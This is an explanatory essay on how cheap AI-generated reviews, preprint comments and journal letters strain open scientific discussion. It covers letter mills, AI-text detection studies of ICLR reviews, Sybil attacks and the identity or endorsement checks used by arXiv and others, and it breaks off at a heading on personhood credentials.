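# Keeping open scientific discussion credible when AI can write reviews and comments cheaply

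## How open scientific discussion works and why cheap AI critique strains it

Open scientific discussion is public criticism of research. It includes the reviews that some conferences publish beside each paper, comments on preprints (papers posted publicly before, or without, formal peer review), letters to journals, and threads on research forums. Traditional peer review happens in private, before publication, between an editor and a few referees. Open discussion supplements it, and some reformers would like most evaluation of research to happen in the open. Hahn (2026), in *Is AI killing scientific reform?*, summarizes their view that authors should release their research and let the field judge it afterward. The case for this rests partly on evidence that journals' publication decisions are surprisingly poor indicators of quality.

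Open scientific discussion depends on critics whose comments are worth answering. A large language model (LLM), an AI system that writes text, can now produce a plausible critique of a paper in minutes. Someone who knows the work must still check whether the critique is right, which often takes hours.

### The channels and who screens them

Some machine-learning conferences run their reviewing on the website OpenReview. ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, posts anonymous reviews of its submissions there and then holds about two weeks of public discussion. Anyone with an account may join in, though outsiders must use their real names. OpenReview activates new profiles immediately for people with an institutional email address, while others may wait up to two weeks for a moderator's approval. Most reviewers are authors themselves. Each submission must have at least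 one author with a publication record who agrees to review three or more papers (a reciprocal reviewer), unless none of its authors qualifies. An area chair, who oversees the reviews of a group of papers, weighs the reviews and replies before the conference decides.

Preprint servers screen more lightly. arXiv, the main one for physics, mathematics and computer science, has no comment section. According to its page *Volunteer Moderators*, hundreds of volunteer experts quickly check whether papers are in the right subject area and whether professional researchers would plausibly want them. If nothing looks wrong, the moderators do nothing and the paper goes up. Even this light screening has come under pressure. In July, CERN Courier (2026) reported that arXiv had clarified its rules in response to a growing number of AI-generated submissions, and that authors who submit unchecked LLM output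 now risk a year's suspension.

bioRxiv, the counterpart in biology, does take comments. As bioRxiv's *Quick Start Guide* (2025) explains, a commenter needs an account, and each comment stays invisible to the public until a moderator approves it. The moderators hold comments to the site's community guidelines and accept or reject them whole, without editing; bioRxiv's *Commenting on preprints* (2022) gives the wait as up to 24 hours.

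PubPeer is a website for commenting on published papers and preprints. Commenters may stay anonymous or use a randomly assigned pseudonym. Moderators check anonymous comments and those from new pseudonymous accounts before they appear, which can take a week. Accounts that have earned the moderators' trust can post directly. PubPeer's *Frequently asked questions* limit comments to "facts, logic and publicly verifiable information" and forbid allegations of misconduct. Moderators reject obvious errors but do not review comments scientifically. PubPeer says it lacks the resources for a job that the whole publishing industry has not managed, and that settling many disputes would require original data that nobody outside the lab can see.

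Journals differ in whether they peer-review letters. *Nature* peer-reviews the critical comments it publishes as Matters Arising, while *The Lancet* does not usually send its correspondence to reviewers, as Maier (2026) points out in *Letter Mills*. Research forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers debate much of the work on AI safety, rely on their readers instead. Members' votes on posts and comments add up to a score called karma, and most of the sorting happens after a comment is posted.

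Checks made before a comment is published mostly cover civility, relevance and the commenter's identity. Peer-reviewed letters are an exception, and an area chair may catch a bad conference review. Otherwise, anyone who wants to know whether a criticism is correct has to check it themselves, and this usually falls to the paper's authors.

### What public criticism is worth

On 9 November 2026, PubPeer published statistics on its fourteen years of operation. The site now holds more than half a million comments, according to Retraction Watch's *Do PubPeer comments make a difference?* (2026). For 20,784 papers, comments preceded a retraction by a median of ten months. The Retraction Watch Database counts 59,843 retractions since PubPeer's launch in October 2012, so comments came before roughly 35% of them. Commenters also discussed some 12,000 papers before a correction and more than 2,500 before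 an expression of concern (a journal's formal warning that a paper may be unreliable).

A comment that precedes a retraction did not necessarily cause it. The journal may already have been investigating, or a tip may have reached it by another route. *The role of PubPeer in retractions of highly-cited articles*, a blog post by the psychologist Dorothy Bishop (writing as deevybee, 2026), looks more closely at 800 papers with at least 100 citations each that journals retracted or withdrew between 2021 and 2025. Many PubPeer comments only record a retraction that has already happened, so Bishop read the threads and coded which came first. She had expected to find earlier comments on 10 to 20% of the papers and found them on 58%. Those comments could have influenced journals without being right, but Bishop argues that publishers retract reluctantly, because a retraction takes staff time, damages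 their reputation and may bring a lawsuit. That seems a fair answer for the retracted papers, but it gives no error rate for comments on all the other papers.

In the same analysis, the ten most prolific commenters with stable names or pseudonyms wrote the first comment on 27% of the papers in the sample. Much of the benefit of public criticism comes from a few people with limited time, and from editors who still take the time to read their comments.

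### What it costs to answer

Suppose a critique takes 5 minutes to generate with an LLM and 4 hours to answer properly, which is 48 times as long. Twenty critiques would then take their sender 100 minutes to generate and the authors 80 hours, or two working weeks, to answer.

Even if the authors can dismiss half of the critiques in 15 minutes each, they still spend 42.5 hours on the full set. A moderator who spends ten minutes reading each critique needs 3 hours 20 minutes, twice as long as the sender spent. Before LLMs, a critic had to read the paper and do the algebra to write a detailed technical objection, which might take as long as writing the reply. That effort limited the number of critiques and deterred most people who did not think they had found a problem. Forums had this protection without writing any rules, and many had little other protection.

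Authors can use LLMs too, and a model may well help them redo a derivation or draft a reply. It helps less with questions about what happened in the study, such as which version of the code produced the figure, why the team excluded eleven patients, or whether the second dataset overlapped with the first. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view of scholarly publishing as a whole in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, which surveys 230 publications and institutional records. In their view, papers and reviews can multiply quickly, but validating the evidence and making decisions that someone will answer for still take a lot of work. They also warn that safeguards tend to move the work and the errors onto other people, which could happen when a forum asks authors or volunteers to do one more check.

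### Letter mills

Maier's essay, published on 4 December 2026, describes a motive for exploiting the imbalance. Maier uses "letter mill" for an operation that has an AI generate credible objections to real papers, then submits the objections to journals for publication credit. The name follows "paper mill", the usual term for a business that manufactures manuscripts or sells places on author lists. A published comment in a famous journal can look like a research paper to anyone who screens a CV by journal name and publication count. The operator doesn't need experiments or data, and the original finding doesn't have to be wrong.

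The essay opens with a doctoral student who receives a courteous email announcing a formal critical comment on the student's paper. The paper omits a detail about its data, so the sender assumed what it was and had an AI derive the consequences. The sender also objects to the student's public code, assuming without checking that it produced the published results, but the code dates from the first submission. Even if every equation in the email is correct, its conclusion fails if the assumption about the data is wrong.

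An invented case shows how this can happen. A paper reports that model A answered 82% of 1,000 test questions correctly and model B 79%, and the authors neglect to mention that both models faced the same questions. A critic assumes two separate sets of 1,000. The standard error of the difference is then

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 1000 + 0.79 × 0.21 / 1000) ≈ 0.0177,

and a gap of 0.03 is only 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of about 2. The critic concludes that A's lead may be chance, and on that assumption the calculation is sound. But with shared questions, only those on which the models disagreed can separate them. Say A alone was right on 50 and B alone on 20. If the models were equally good, each of those 70 questions would be a coin toss, and a split of 50 to 20 lies (50 − 20) / √70 ≈ 3.6 standard errors from even. A's lead is solid. No amount of checking the critic's algebra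 would have revealed this, because the mistake sits in a fact about the experiment that only the authors can supply, and they have to dig out the question-by-question results to do it. (They should have reported the design in the first place, so the critique is not worthless. It just does not show what it set out to show.)

Journal procedures can add to this burden. *Nature* requires anyone planning a Matters Arising to send the original authors a detailed account of the concerns before submitting. This is useful because many disputes should end at that stage. But as Maier observes, it also means authors are asked to do work before any editor has judged whether the objection merits attention. If the authors do not reply, the critic can report that and submit anyway. *Nature* gives two weeks without a response as an example.

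Maier describes an incentive and a scenario but doesn't establish how many such operations exist. Counts of letters to journals show a surge since chatbots became common, but not why people wrote them.

### Four problems that need different remedies

Complaints about "AI comments" run together several things that a moderator would have to treat differently.

AI-written text is text whose wording and judgements both come mainly from an LLM. It is easy to confuse with AI-polished text, where a person made the judgements and an LLM edited the wording. For example, a researcher might draft a careful review in uncertain English and have a chatbot tidy it. Labels and detectors (programs that estimate from the text alone whether an LLM wrote it) are about where the wording came from, not who made the judgements, so a forum that acts on wording alone can punish that careful reviewer.

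A reviewer can ask an LLM for a paper's weaknesses and then write them up by hand, which may leave no trace of the delegated judgement in the text. ICML's *LLM Policy*, which governs reviewing at the International Conference on Machine Learning, bans reviewers from asking an LLM about strengths and weaknesses or having it suggest the key points or outline of a review. It also holds them responsible for the full content of what they submit. A detector is little use for enforcing the ban, and chairs would learn more by asking the reviewer to defend a specific point.

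Failing to disclose LLM use is a problem of honesty, even when the use itself would have been acceptable. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* permits limited help if reviewers disclose it and also submit the assessment they first wrote themselves, which the chairs can compare with the final version. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an anonymous survey after ICML 2026 in which 22.5% of reviewers under a complete ban said they had used an LLM anyway. Of those allowed limited help, 36.5% admitted at least one use that their policy excluded. The survey drew 1,486 responses at a conference with more than 17,000 reviewers, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but breaking the rules was clearly common.

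One party can also post through many accounts, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. This does not require AI, but an LLM makes it easy to give each account a different writing style. Identity checks are the natural remedy, but they can harm honest critics. Bishop notes that some PubPeer commenters use a new pseudonym for every post. A junior researcher criticising a powerful laboratory may have good reason to do this.

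### Three kinds of harm

The arithmetic above measures one harm, lost time. Authors lose time first, then moderators and area chairs, many of whom are volunteers.

A false impression of consensus can do damage even if nobody replies to the comments. Readers who see eight objections to a paper tend to assume that eight people found something wrong. PubPeer tells readers to interpret numbers of comments with "great caution" and rejects anonymous comments that merely support an earlier one. An LLM makes that rule easier to get around because it can restate one objection eight ways with different emphasis. Identity checks would stop one person from posting all eight, but they wouldn't help if eight people each asked the same chatbot about the paper, got the same mistaken objection, and posted it in good faith.

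The remaining harm is that people ignore sound criticism along with the rest. PubPeer's moderators already worry about a mild form of this, and warn commenters that overheated language gives people an excuse to ignore the comment and the site generally. "An AI wrote that" is a more convenient excuse, and harder to rebut. Suppose a forum gets ten critical comments a month, five of them sound, and AI then adds forty more, of which four are sound. The number of sound comments rises from five to nine, but their share falls from half to 18%. A reader who opens five comments at random will now find no sound ones about a third of the time, which almost never happened before. Readers and authors could then reasonably stop reading the comments.

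Organisers may also close public comments to everyone. In November 2025 a bug in OpenReview exposed the names of anonymous reviewers, and a malicious commenter posted them on 600 ICLR papers. ICLR had the comments deleted and the commenter blocked, and it froze all public comments. ICLR did not report that AI was involved, but one person had reached 600 discussions, and the fastest available response also shut out honest commenters.

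Ignoring all AI critique would be a mistake because it finds real errors. Google's Paper Assistant Tool, an experimental system built on its Gemini models, gives authors feedback on computer science papers before they submit them. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after a trial at ICML, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said the tool had found significant gaps in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. This figure is self-reported, and authors who found the tool useful may have been more likely to respond. Still, a gap that takes more than an hour to fix is rarely a matter of phrasing. In the ICLR programme, only the authors see the feedback, not reviewers or area chairs, so a wrong remark takes some time to read but doesn't require a public reply.

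## Measuring how much of the discussion AI writes

An organiser who suspects that AI is writing much of a discussion needs to know whether it is, and what kind of text it is writing, before choosing a remedy. Much of the evidence comes from ICLR, because anyone can download its reviews.

### Pangram's scan of ICLR 2026

In November 2025, many ICLR authors were complaining about AI-written reviews, one of which reportedly contained 40 AI-generated questions. The computer scientist Graham Neubig offered a bounty to anyone who would measure the problem, and Pangram, which sells AI-text detectors, took up the offer. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) describes the result. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026), which later analysed the same data, reports that the scan covered 19,490 papers and about 75,800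 reviews.

Pangram's tool, EditLens, sorts texts into five classes, from fully human-written through three degrees of AI editing to fully AI-generated. It classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and detected some AI involvement in more than half. Pangram has an obvious interest in such a result, and Emi ends the post by urging conferences and publishers to adopt AI detection. But the company published its labels, so others could examine them.

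As a control, Pangram ran EditLens on ICLR's 2022 reviews, which predate ChatGPT. The tool wrongly classed about one in 1,000 as lightly edited, one in 10,000 as heavily edited, and none as fully AI-generated. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) counts 13,161 reviews for that year. With no errors in 13,161 reviews, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 13,161. At that rate, the tool would have produced about 17 false alarms if people had written all 75,800 of the newer reviews. So false alarms on ordinary human writing can't explain the 15,899 it classed as fully AI-generated.

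Nobody had ChatGPT to polish a review in 2022, so this control doesn't measure how often EditLens classes an AI-polished review as fully AI-written. Detectors disagree on this distinction. *Sem-Detect* (2026) introduces a rival tool and compares it with EditLens on reviews of about 600 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers. EditLens classed 24% of the reviews as AI-generated, 32% as refined by an LLM and 44% as human, while Sem-Detect classed 5%, 61% and 34% that way.

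Nobody knows the true labels, so the comparison doesn't show which tool is more accurate. Across the whole conference, 24% would be about 18,200 reviews and 5% about 3,800. Both tools detect AI involvement in more than half of the reviews, so that part of Pangram's result looks fairly solid. It is still uncertain how many reviewers also let AI make the judgement, because the two estimates differ by a factor of almost five.

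In its retrospective on the review process, ICLR (2026) reports that it ran two detectors on every review and alerted area chairs when both classed a review as entirely LLM-generated. The retrospective doesn't give the number of alerts, which would have been a useful check on Pangram's count because each alert required two detectors to agree.

### What the flagged reviews were like

Baumann and colleagues' analysis is independent of Pangram but relies on labels from the company's detector. The reviews labelled fully AI-generated averaged 507 words, and the rest averaged 424. Length used to be a rough sign that a reviewer had put effort into assessing a paper. Emi argues that it can now be a sign of little effort, and that authors lose time searching long reviews for substance.

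To test the labels, Baumann and colleagues searched 159,775 public comments by ICLR authors and found 58 that accused a particular review of being AI-generated. EditLens had classed 50 of those reviews as fully AI-generated and only two as fully human. This agreement supports the labels, though perhaps less than it seems to, because Pangram had posted them on a public website and some authors may have looked there before complaining. The count of 58 is more useful to organisers, because it shows that complaints are a very poor way to measure prevalence. Even if Pangram overstated the number of AI-written reviews fivefold, there were still more than 3,000, and authors publicly challenged fewer than 2% of them.

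The scores are harder to interpret. Emi found that reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores, and concluded that reviewers were delegating their judgement to AI as well as their wording. Another possible explanation is that generous or hurried reviewers may be more likely to use AI. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, a blog post about the affair, notes that earlier community analyses had found AI reviews harsher. It also describes a promising paper whose authors withdrew it after two very negative reviews, both of which Pangram classed as entirely AI-generated.

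*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) helps to explain the higher averages. In reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025, LLM-aided reviewers scored human-written papers about 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and LLM-aided papers about 0.63 points higher. After accounting for paper quality, the researchers found that the larger gap arose because LLM-aided reviewers were more lenient towards weak papers, and LLM-aided papers were more often weak, not because those reviewers favoured LLM-aided papers. When the researchers had an LLM write entire reviews, its ratings were so close together that they barely separated good papers from bad.

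Baumann and colleagues found something similar in the final decisions. They looked at ICLR 2026 papers that had both AI-generated reviews and other reviews. When an accepted paper was paired at random with a rejected one, the accepted paper had the higher average score from the AI-generated reviews 71% of the time, and from all the other reviews 82% of the time. Part of this gap arises because papers tended to have more of the other reviews to average. Among papers with at least two of each kind, the figures were 75% and 80%. ICLR had also alerted area chairs to suspect reviews, and they may have given these less weight, which would widen the gap too. AI-generated scores evidently carried some information, but less than the other scores did.

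### Estimating a share without judging any single text

A forum may want to know how much of its discussion AI writes without accusing anybody. Liang and colleagues worked out a way to do this after ChatGPT's release. They treated a collection of reviews as a mixture, in which an LLM wrote or substantially changed a share α of the sentences and people wrote the rest. If a word appears in a fraction p of human sentences and a fraction q of LLM sentences, then its frequency in the whole collection should be

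f = (1 − α)p + αq, so that α = (f − p) / (q − p).

For p they used conference reviews from before ChatGPT. For q they had an LLM review the same papers with the same instructions.

In an invented example, an adjective appears in 1% of human sentences and 12% of LLM sentences, and a forum finds it in 2.1% of 50,000 sentences. The estimated LLM share is then α = (2.1 − 1) / (12 − 1) = 10%, with a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. Of the 1,050 sentences containing the word, LLMs wrote about 600 and people wrote about 450. A moderator who treated the word as proof of AI would be wrong about 43% of the sentences it appears in and would miss 4,400 of the 5,000 LLM sentences. The word gives a good estimate of the overall share even though it is weak evidence about any one sentence. With 500 sentences instead of 50,000, the margin grows to nearly 12 points, which is too wide for the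 estimate to be useful.

The real method combines the evidence from all the non-technical adjectives in each sentence, then finds the value of α that makes the observed text most probable. When Liang and colleagues tested it on known mixtures of human and AI reviews, their estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the truth. They then estimated that LLMs had written or substantially changed 10.6% of the sentences in ICLR 2024 reviews. Their estimate for the last ICLR reviews before ChatGPT was 1.6%, though the true figure should have been about zero. Estimates for three other AI conferences in 2023 ranged from 6.5% to 16.9%. Reviews for *Nature* and its sister journals showed no significant rise at that point. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026), which uses a different method to follow ICLR and *Nature Communications* through 2025, describes AI text as increasingly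 common in peer reviews.

The method measures wording, so α could be high even if reviewers did all the thinking themselves. Light proofreading by ChatGPT barely changed the estimate, but when Liang and colleagues had an LLM expand a person's bullet points into a full review, the result counted as AI text.

The method also goes out of date. If people in the example have picked up the adjective from chatbots and now use it in 1.5% of sentences, the true α is 5.7%, not 10%. If instead newer models use it in only 6% of sentences, α is 22%. A forum that tries this in 2026 has to generate new comparison texts with current models, and it can't easily get recent human text it knows is free of AI.

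Estimates for ICLR therefore differ in what they count as well as in the year they cover:

| Source | Reviews | What the estimate counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | ICLR 2024 | Sentences that an LLM wrote or substantially changed | 10.6% |
| Sharma and colleagues | ICLR 2025 | Reviews with more than 15% LLM text | 26.7% |
| Emi | ICLR 2026 | Reviews that EditLens classes as fully AI-generated | 21% |
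| *Sem-Detect* | ICLR 2026 (sample) | Reviews that Sem-Detect classes as fully AI-generated | 5% |

These figures don't form a trend. Sharma and colleagues did find that AI use in ICLR reviews almost doubled in a year by their own measure, but they applied Liang's method to reviews one at a time, which makes it much less accurate.

Comparisons within one collection are safer, since the same errors affect both groups. Liang and colleagues found more AI text in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, in reviews with low self-reported confidence, and in reviews by people who were less likely to reply to the authors' rebuttals. A forum with enough text from both new and old accounts could compare them in the same way.

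### Letters to journals

For letters, the main evidence is how many each author published and when. In *Robot pen pals*, Chaccour, Arrondo and colleagues started from a suspicious letter about one of their own papers. According to *Pandora's Box*, a later commentary on the case, the paper was about malaria, and the letter cited earlier work by two of the researchers that didn't support the letter's claims. The letter's author had published no letters by 2024 and published more than 80 in 2025.

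The team downloaded the records of every letter to the editor in PubMed, the main index of medical research, from 2005 to September 2025 (more than 730,000 letters). The yearly number peaked in 2013 because of a change in indexing, again in 2020 during the pandemic, and a third time in 2023 as generative AI became popular. The 2023 peak was especially strong among a small group of authors. As a group, they went from the bottom 5% of output in 2005–2022 to the top 5% in 2023–2025, largely displacing other letter writers.

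*The crisis of manufactured scholarship*, a commentary on AI letters in medicine, describes "prolific debutantes" as people who had no previously published letters and suddenly joined the top 5% of letter writers. It also reports a 376% increase in authors who published ten or more letters in their debut year. *Pandora's Box* reports that the group's letters appeared in 1,930 journals, with 175 in *The Lancet* and 122 in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

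The group's rise from the bottom to the top is partly a result of how Chaccour and colleagues selected it: they picked authors whose output had grown unusually, and some people will fit that description in any period. The increase in the number of prolific newcomers and its timing are better evidence of AI use. It would also be hard to go from no letters to 80 publishable ones in a year without AI.

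This evidence doesn't show that LLMs wrote any particular letter, or even most of the letters. The peaks of 2013 and 2020 occurred without chatbots, and a company selling authorship could produce a similar pattern with human writers. Chaccour and colleagues say only that the growth "seems attributable" to generative AI, whereas *Pandora's Box* states as fact that the debutantes used it. Applying Liang's method to the debutantes' letters and to other letters in the same journals would test this directly. The counts also exclude letters that editors rejected, so editors may be facing a larger surge than readers see.

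### Different places, different shares

On 20 October 2026, openRxiv, which runs bioRxiv and its medical counterpart medRxiv, said its servers were "yet to see the kind of deluge other archives are experiencing" (*How we're approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv*). It did report increases in AI-assisted submissions and in automated access to its papers. The statement is about preprints and gives no figures for comments. openRxiv requires authors to be verifiable people with an affiliation, which may have kept out some AI-generated submissions, but biologists may also use LLMs differently from machine-learning researchers.

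The same detector can give very different figures for related collections of papers. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, ran Pangram on the 969 submissions to its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view, and 273 (28.2%) received the maximum AI score. This score means that Pangram detected AI-generated text in every segment of a paper, not that an LLM wrote every word. Pangram had classed about 1% of accepted ICLR 2026 papers as AI-generated. Forum debate is probably more like position papers than experimental work, so the higher figure should worry forum moderators more.

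ICLR 2027 has far more papers under review than earlier growth predicted, but no one knows how much of the increase is due to AI. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, count 40,458 papers, up from 18,791 the year before. The earlier trend predicted about 26,400. By 6 November those papers had 125,048 reviews, or 3.09 each, compared with 3.8 to 4.1 in the previous four years. A common explanation for the jump in papers is that AI makes writing easier, but Arbuzov and colleagues stress that nothing in their data tests this.

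ICLR may soon be able to measure AI-written judgement directly. It asks reviewers for their unaided first assessments and, if they polish with an LLM, for everything they typed into it. Comparing this material with the final reviews for a random sample would separate AI-written from AI-polished reviews better than running a detector on the final text alone. Some reviewers will fake the first assessment. Faking is less of a problem in anonymous surveys, but a survey like the one Dudík reported at ICML covers only people willing to answer.

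### What a moderator should count

A small forum has too little text for Liang's method and no drafts written without AI for comparison. Four counts from its own records would be more useful for deciding what to do than the overall share of text written by AI.

The simplest measure is the number of comments per account. A moderator can count each account's critiques per month and watch for a jump like the one from zero to 80 letters. Chaccour and colleagues also used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each contributor's share of the total. Ten equally active accounts give an index of 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. If one of them writes half of all the comments and the others stay equal, the index rises to about 0.28, the same as for 3.6 equally active accounts. High volume is only a reason to look closer, since a few prolific commenters also do much of PubPeer's useful work. Someone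 who posts through many accounts will lower the index.

Repeated phrases can expose one person who generates many reviews with the same prompt. Baumann and colleagues had two LLMs from late 2025 review 60 papers, each with a fixed prompt, and one model used the phrase "how does the method handle" for 21.7% of the papers. In a sample of reviews from the real conference that Pangram classed as fully AI-generated, the most common phrase appeared in only 0.8%, hardly more than the 0.5% for other reviews. Searching for stock phrases should therefore work against one operator with one prompt, but fail against hundreds of reviewers who each use a chatbot in their own way. *The crisis of manufactured scholarship* reports that journal editors describe near-identical critiques within days of a study's publication, which matches the first case.

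Moderators should also compare the objections that different comments raise. In the same experiment, the weaknesses and questions listed in AI reviews of a given paper were much more alike than those listed in human reviews (0.84 against 0.66, on a scale where 1 means the same). Eight comments may contain only two distinct objections, so moderators would help readers by posting the number of distinct objections above the thread.

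Speed is easy to measure from timestamps. How quickly one account moves between papers matters more than how soon a critique follows a paper, since an expert on the topic may spot a flaw in an hour. Detailed critiques of six unrelated papers in an afternoon suggest that nobody checked their content. But the person may have saved up a month's work and posted it all at once, so the sensible response is to ask them a question about one of the critiques.

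Counting errors per critique takes the most work but comes closest to measuring the harm. One review that circulated at ICLR complained of "too much empty space", probably because the LLM couldn't read the figures, and another said that a paper lacked information it contained. Such mistakes take minutes to confirm. A moderator could draw 40 recent critiques at random and spend 15 minutes on one checkable claim in each, such as whether the paper omits a control or whether a reference exists, for a total of ten hours. If 12 of the 40 claims are wrong, the estimated error rate is 30%, plus or minus 14 percentage points.

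That figure needs a comparison, because people made mistakes before LLMs. Suppose the checker spends another ten hours on 40 critiques from before ChatGPT and finds four wrong claims, or 10%. The difference of 20 percentage points is 2.3 standard errors, enough to take seriously, provided the checker didn't know which critiques were old. A forum too young to have critiques from before ChatGPT can use ones by its established members for comparison, though these may be more accurate than the average critique was back then. The number of wrong critiques each month matters as well. If the error rate stays at 10% while critiques rise from 50 a month to 400, authors face 40 wrong ones a month instead of five.

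## Deciding who may post: identity checks and vouching

A moderator who finds eight similar objections under a paper will want to know whether eight people wrote them. Forums can ask newcomers for anything from a working email address to a passport. These checks differ in how hard they are to fake and in what they do. Some limit how many accounts one person can open, some identify a person who can be held responsible for what an account posts, and some only confirm that a colleague thinks the newcomer belongs in the field.

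### Why open accounts need something scarce

The computer scientist John Douceur named the Sybil attack, in which one participant poses as many, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), a paper on computer networks with nobody in charge. Participants in such a network see only messages, so they can tell two identities apart only by demanding something that one participant couldn't supply twice, such as the solution to a hard puzzle within the same minute. An attacker with ρ times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can still pass as about ρ participants. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can take them in turn and create as many identities as they like. Douceur concluded that without a central authority to certify identities, the attack is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

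A research forum's moderators are a central authority, but they see only text arriving over a network. To limit the number of accounts, they have to ask for something hard to get in quantity, such as money, a university post, a colleague's recommendation, a passport or a record of useful contributions. The effort of writing convincing criticism used to limit them too, but LLMs have largely removed that effort.

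The simplest substitute is to charge for accounts. At $10 each, eight accounts cost $80, which is little to someone who wants to discredit a rival's paper, but $10 may be a day's pay for an honest student in a poor country. Raising the fee would drive away the student long before it deterred the attacker. Douceur's ρ, the ratio of an attacker's resources to those of the poorest honest participant, is large here.

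### What each check proves

The table runs roughly from the weakest check to the strongest.

| Check | What it proves | What it costs the user | Whom it shuts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | Someone can read mail sent to it | A minute | Almost nobody |
| Institutional email | An organisation gave this person an address | Little, but it reveals the employer to the forum | Independent researchers, people between jobs, many retired researchers |
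| ORCID record | Someone registered an identifier, to which publishers or employers may have added entries | A few minutes | Almost nobody if an empty record is enough, newcomers if it isn't |
| Endorsement | An established author is willing to vouch | Finding that author | People without contacts in the field |
| Government document | Someone presented an accepted document, usually with a matching face | Handing over a legal name and a photograph | People without accepted documents, and those who can't risk giving their name |
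| Personhood credential | The account belongs to a real person who can open only a few | Enrolling with an issuer | People whom the issuer can't reach or refuses |

Requiring an email address does little to stop a Sybil attack because anyone can create dozens of addresses. Requiring an institutional address is better, but a large university issues them to tens of thousands of students.

ORCID, a nonprofit registry, gives researchers a free identifier that stays with them when they change jobs. Anyone can register with an email address and enter their own employer and publications, so an empty or self-written record is hardly better evidence of identity than the email address alone. Entries added by a publisher or university are harder to fake, and moderators should look for those. SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, has begun to require an ORCID account from submitting authors,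 who previously needed only a working email address. Its volunteers had been receiving many AI-generated submissions and had no technical means of identifying them. An ORCID account doesn't show how a paper was written either, but it makes a throwaway identity slightly harder to set up.

An affiliation is also useful after something has gone wrong. openRxiv requires authors to have one so that there is an organisation to turn to "if there are allegations of fraud or misconduct." A university can interview a researcher and inspect laboratory records, which a preprint server can't do. But someone has to confirm the affiliation. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that some submitters had named a scientific collaboration on a paper when they had no connection to the collaboration and hadn't told it.

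openRxiv's rule covers the authors of preprints. A forum that applied it to critics would lose some of the people it most needs to hear from. A postdoc who suspects fraud in their own department would have to name the department as the place to send complaints about them.

Checking a government document ties an account to a legal identity, but it also leaves copies of passports with the forum or its contractor. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed images of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Most volunteer-run research forums have no reason to keep such documents and could not protect them any better.

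### arXiv's new endorsement rule

arXiv requires an endorsement, in which an established author vouches for a newcomer, before someone submits a first paper or a first paper in a new category. Most people never noticed this requirement in the past because arXiv automatically endorsed most authors with an address at a known academic institution or research facility. In January 2026, it stopped treating the address as enough. According to *Math Endorsement*, newcomers in mathematics get automatic endorsement only if they have an institutional address and have claimed a paper that a co-author already submitted. Everyone else needs a personal endorsement.

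arXiv describes the aim as verifying that contributors belong to the scientific community in a way that can scale with its growth. The pressure had been building for some time. The research institute Data & Society published a graph from arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, that shows the rejection rate climbing after ChatGPT's release. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that the number of papers held back for closer review had risen even faster than rejections.

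Even quick checks add up at arXiv's size. Feder (2026) reported in *Physics Today* that arXiv received an average of roughly 24,000 submissions a month and had some 300 volunteer moderators. One former moderator, the astrophysicist Ralph Wijers, spent about 30 seconds on each paper. At that speed, 24,000 papers take 200 hours. The 40,363 submissions arXiv received in September 2026 would take 336 hours, plus extra time for doubtful cases. Those submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, as Boboris reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026).

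So the endorsement rule did not stop the growth. It may have slowed it, but monthly totals don't separate newcomers from established authors or show how many people the rule kept out. One reason to expect a modest effect is that Boboris describes a sharp increase in submissions per author, and an author already endorsed in a category doesn't need another endorsement to submit further papers there.

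On 1 October arXiv therefore tightened its limit on how often each author may submit, calling the change a stopgap. It received another record number of submissions that month, 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the limit. A limit per author works only if authors can't open second accounts, so the endorsement rule may matter more now than it did on its own.

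Douceur also showed that if a system admits newcomers vouched for by q existing members, q dishonest members acting together can admit as many false identities as they like. arXiv asks for one endorsement, so q is 1. To limit the damage, it counts only papers between three months and five years old towards the right to endorse, so new arrivals cannot vouch for others straight away. It can also withdraw endorsements and suspend endorsers.

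Requiring three endorsements would be safer, but it would make posting harder for honest outsiders. If one stranger in twenty agrees to vouch, a newcomer has to write to about 20 people for one endorsement and about 60 for three, and arXiv considers it inappropriate to email large numbers of potential endorsers at once. A doctoral student can ask a supervisor instead of strangers.

Endorsing has also become more work. Martin Monperrus receives many requests, and more since generative AI arrived. In a published protocol, Monperrus asks for a LinkedIn profile with LinkedIn's identity badge and a full draft of the paper, then runs the draft through an automated AI review. arXiv only expects endorsers to know the person or see the paper, and to check that it suits the subject area. They don't have to verify that it is correct. Monperrus's caution is understandable, but a newcomer may have to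 pass a private company's identity check and an AI review before arXiv's own moderators see the paper.

Newcomers without contacts end up asking for endorsements in public. In *Public ML Community Post*, Ousley asks strangers on a machine-learning forum for an endorsement and offers to review work or give feedback in return. An endorsement given in exchange for a favour is weaker evidence than one from a colleague who knows the work, though there is nothing dishonest in the offer.

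Others can't find an endorser at all. *Open Letter* (2026) describes an independent researcher who disclosed a disability to arXiv and asked for an accommodation. According to the letter, arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions." The letter gives one side of a dispute, but it sensibly suggests that arXiv take unendorsed papers provisionally and have its own staff review them. However, staff would then have to read the submissions that endorsement keeps away from them.

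### Personhood credentials

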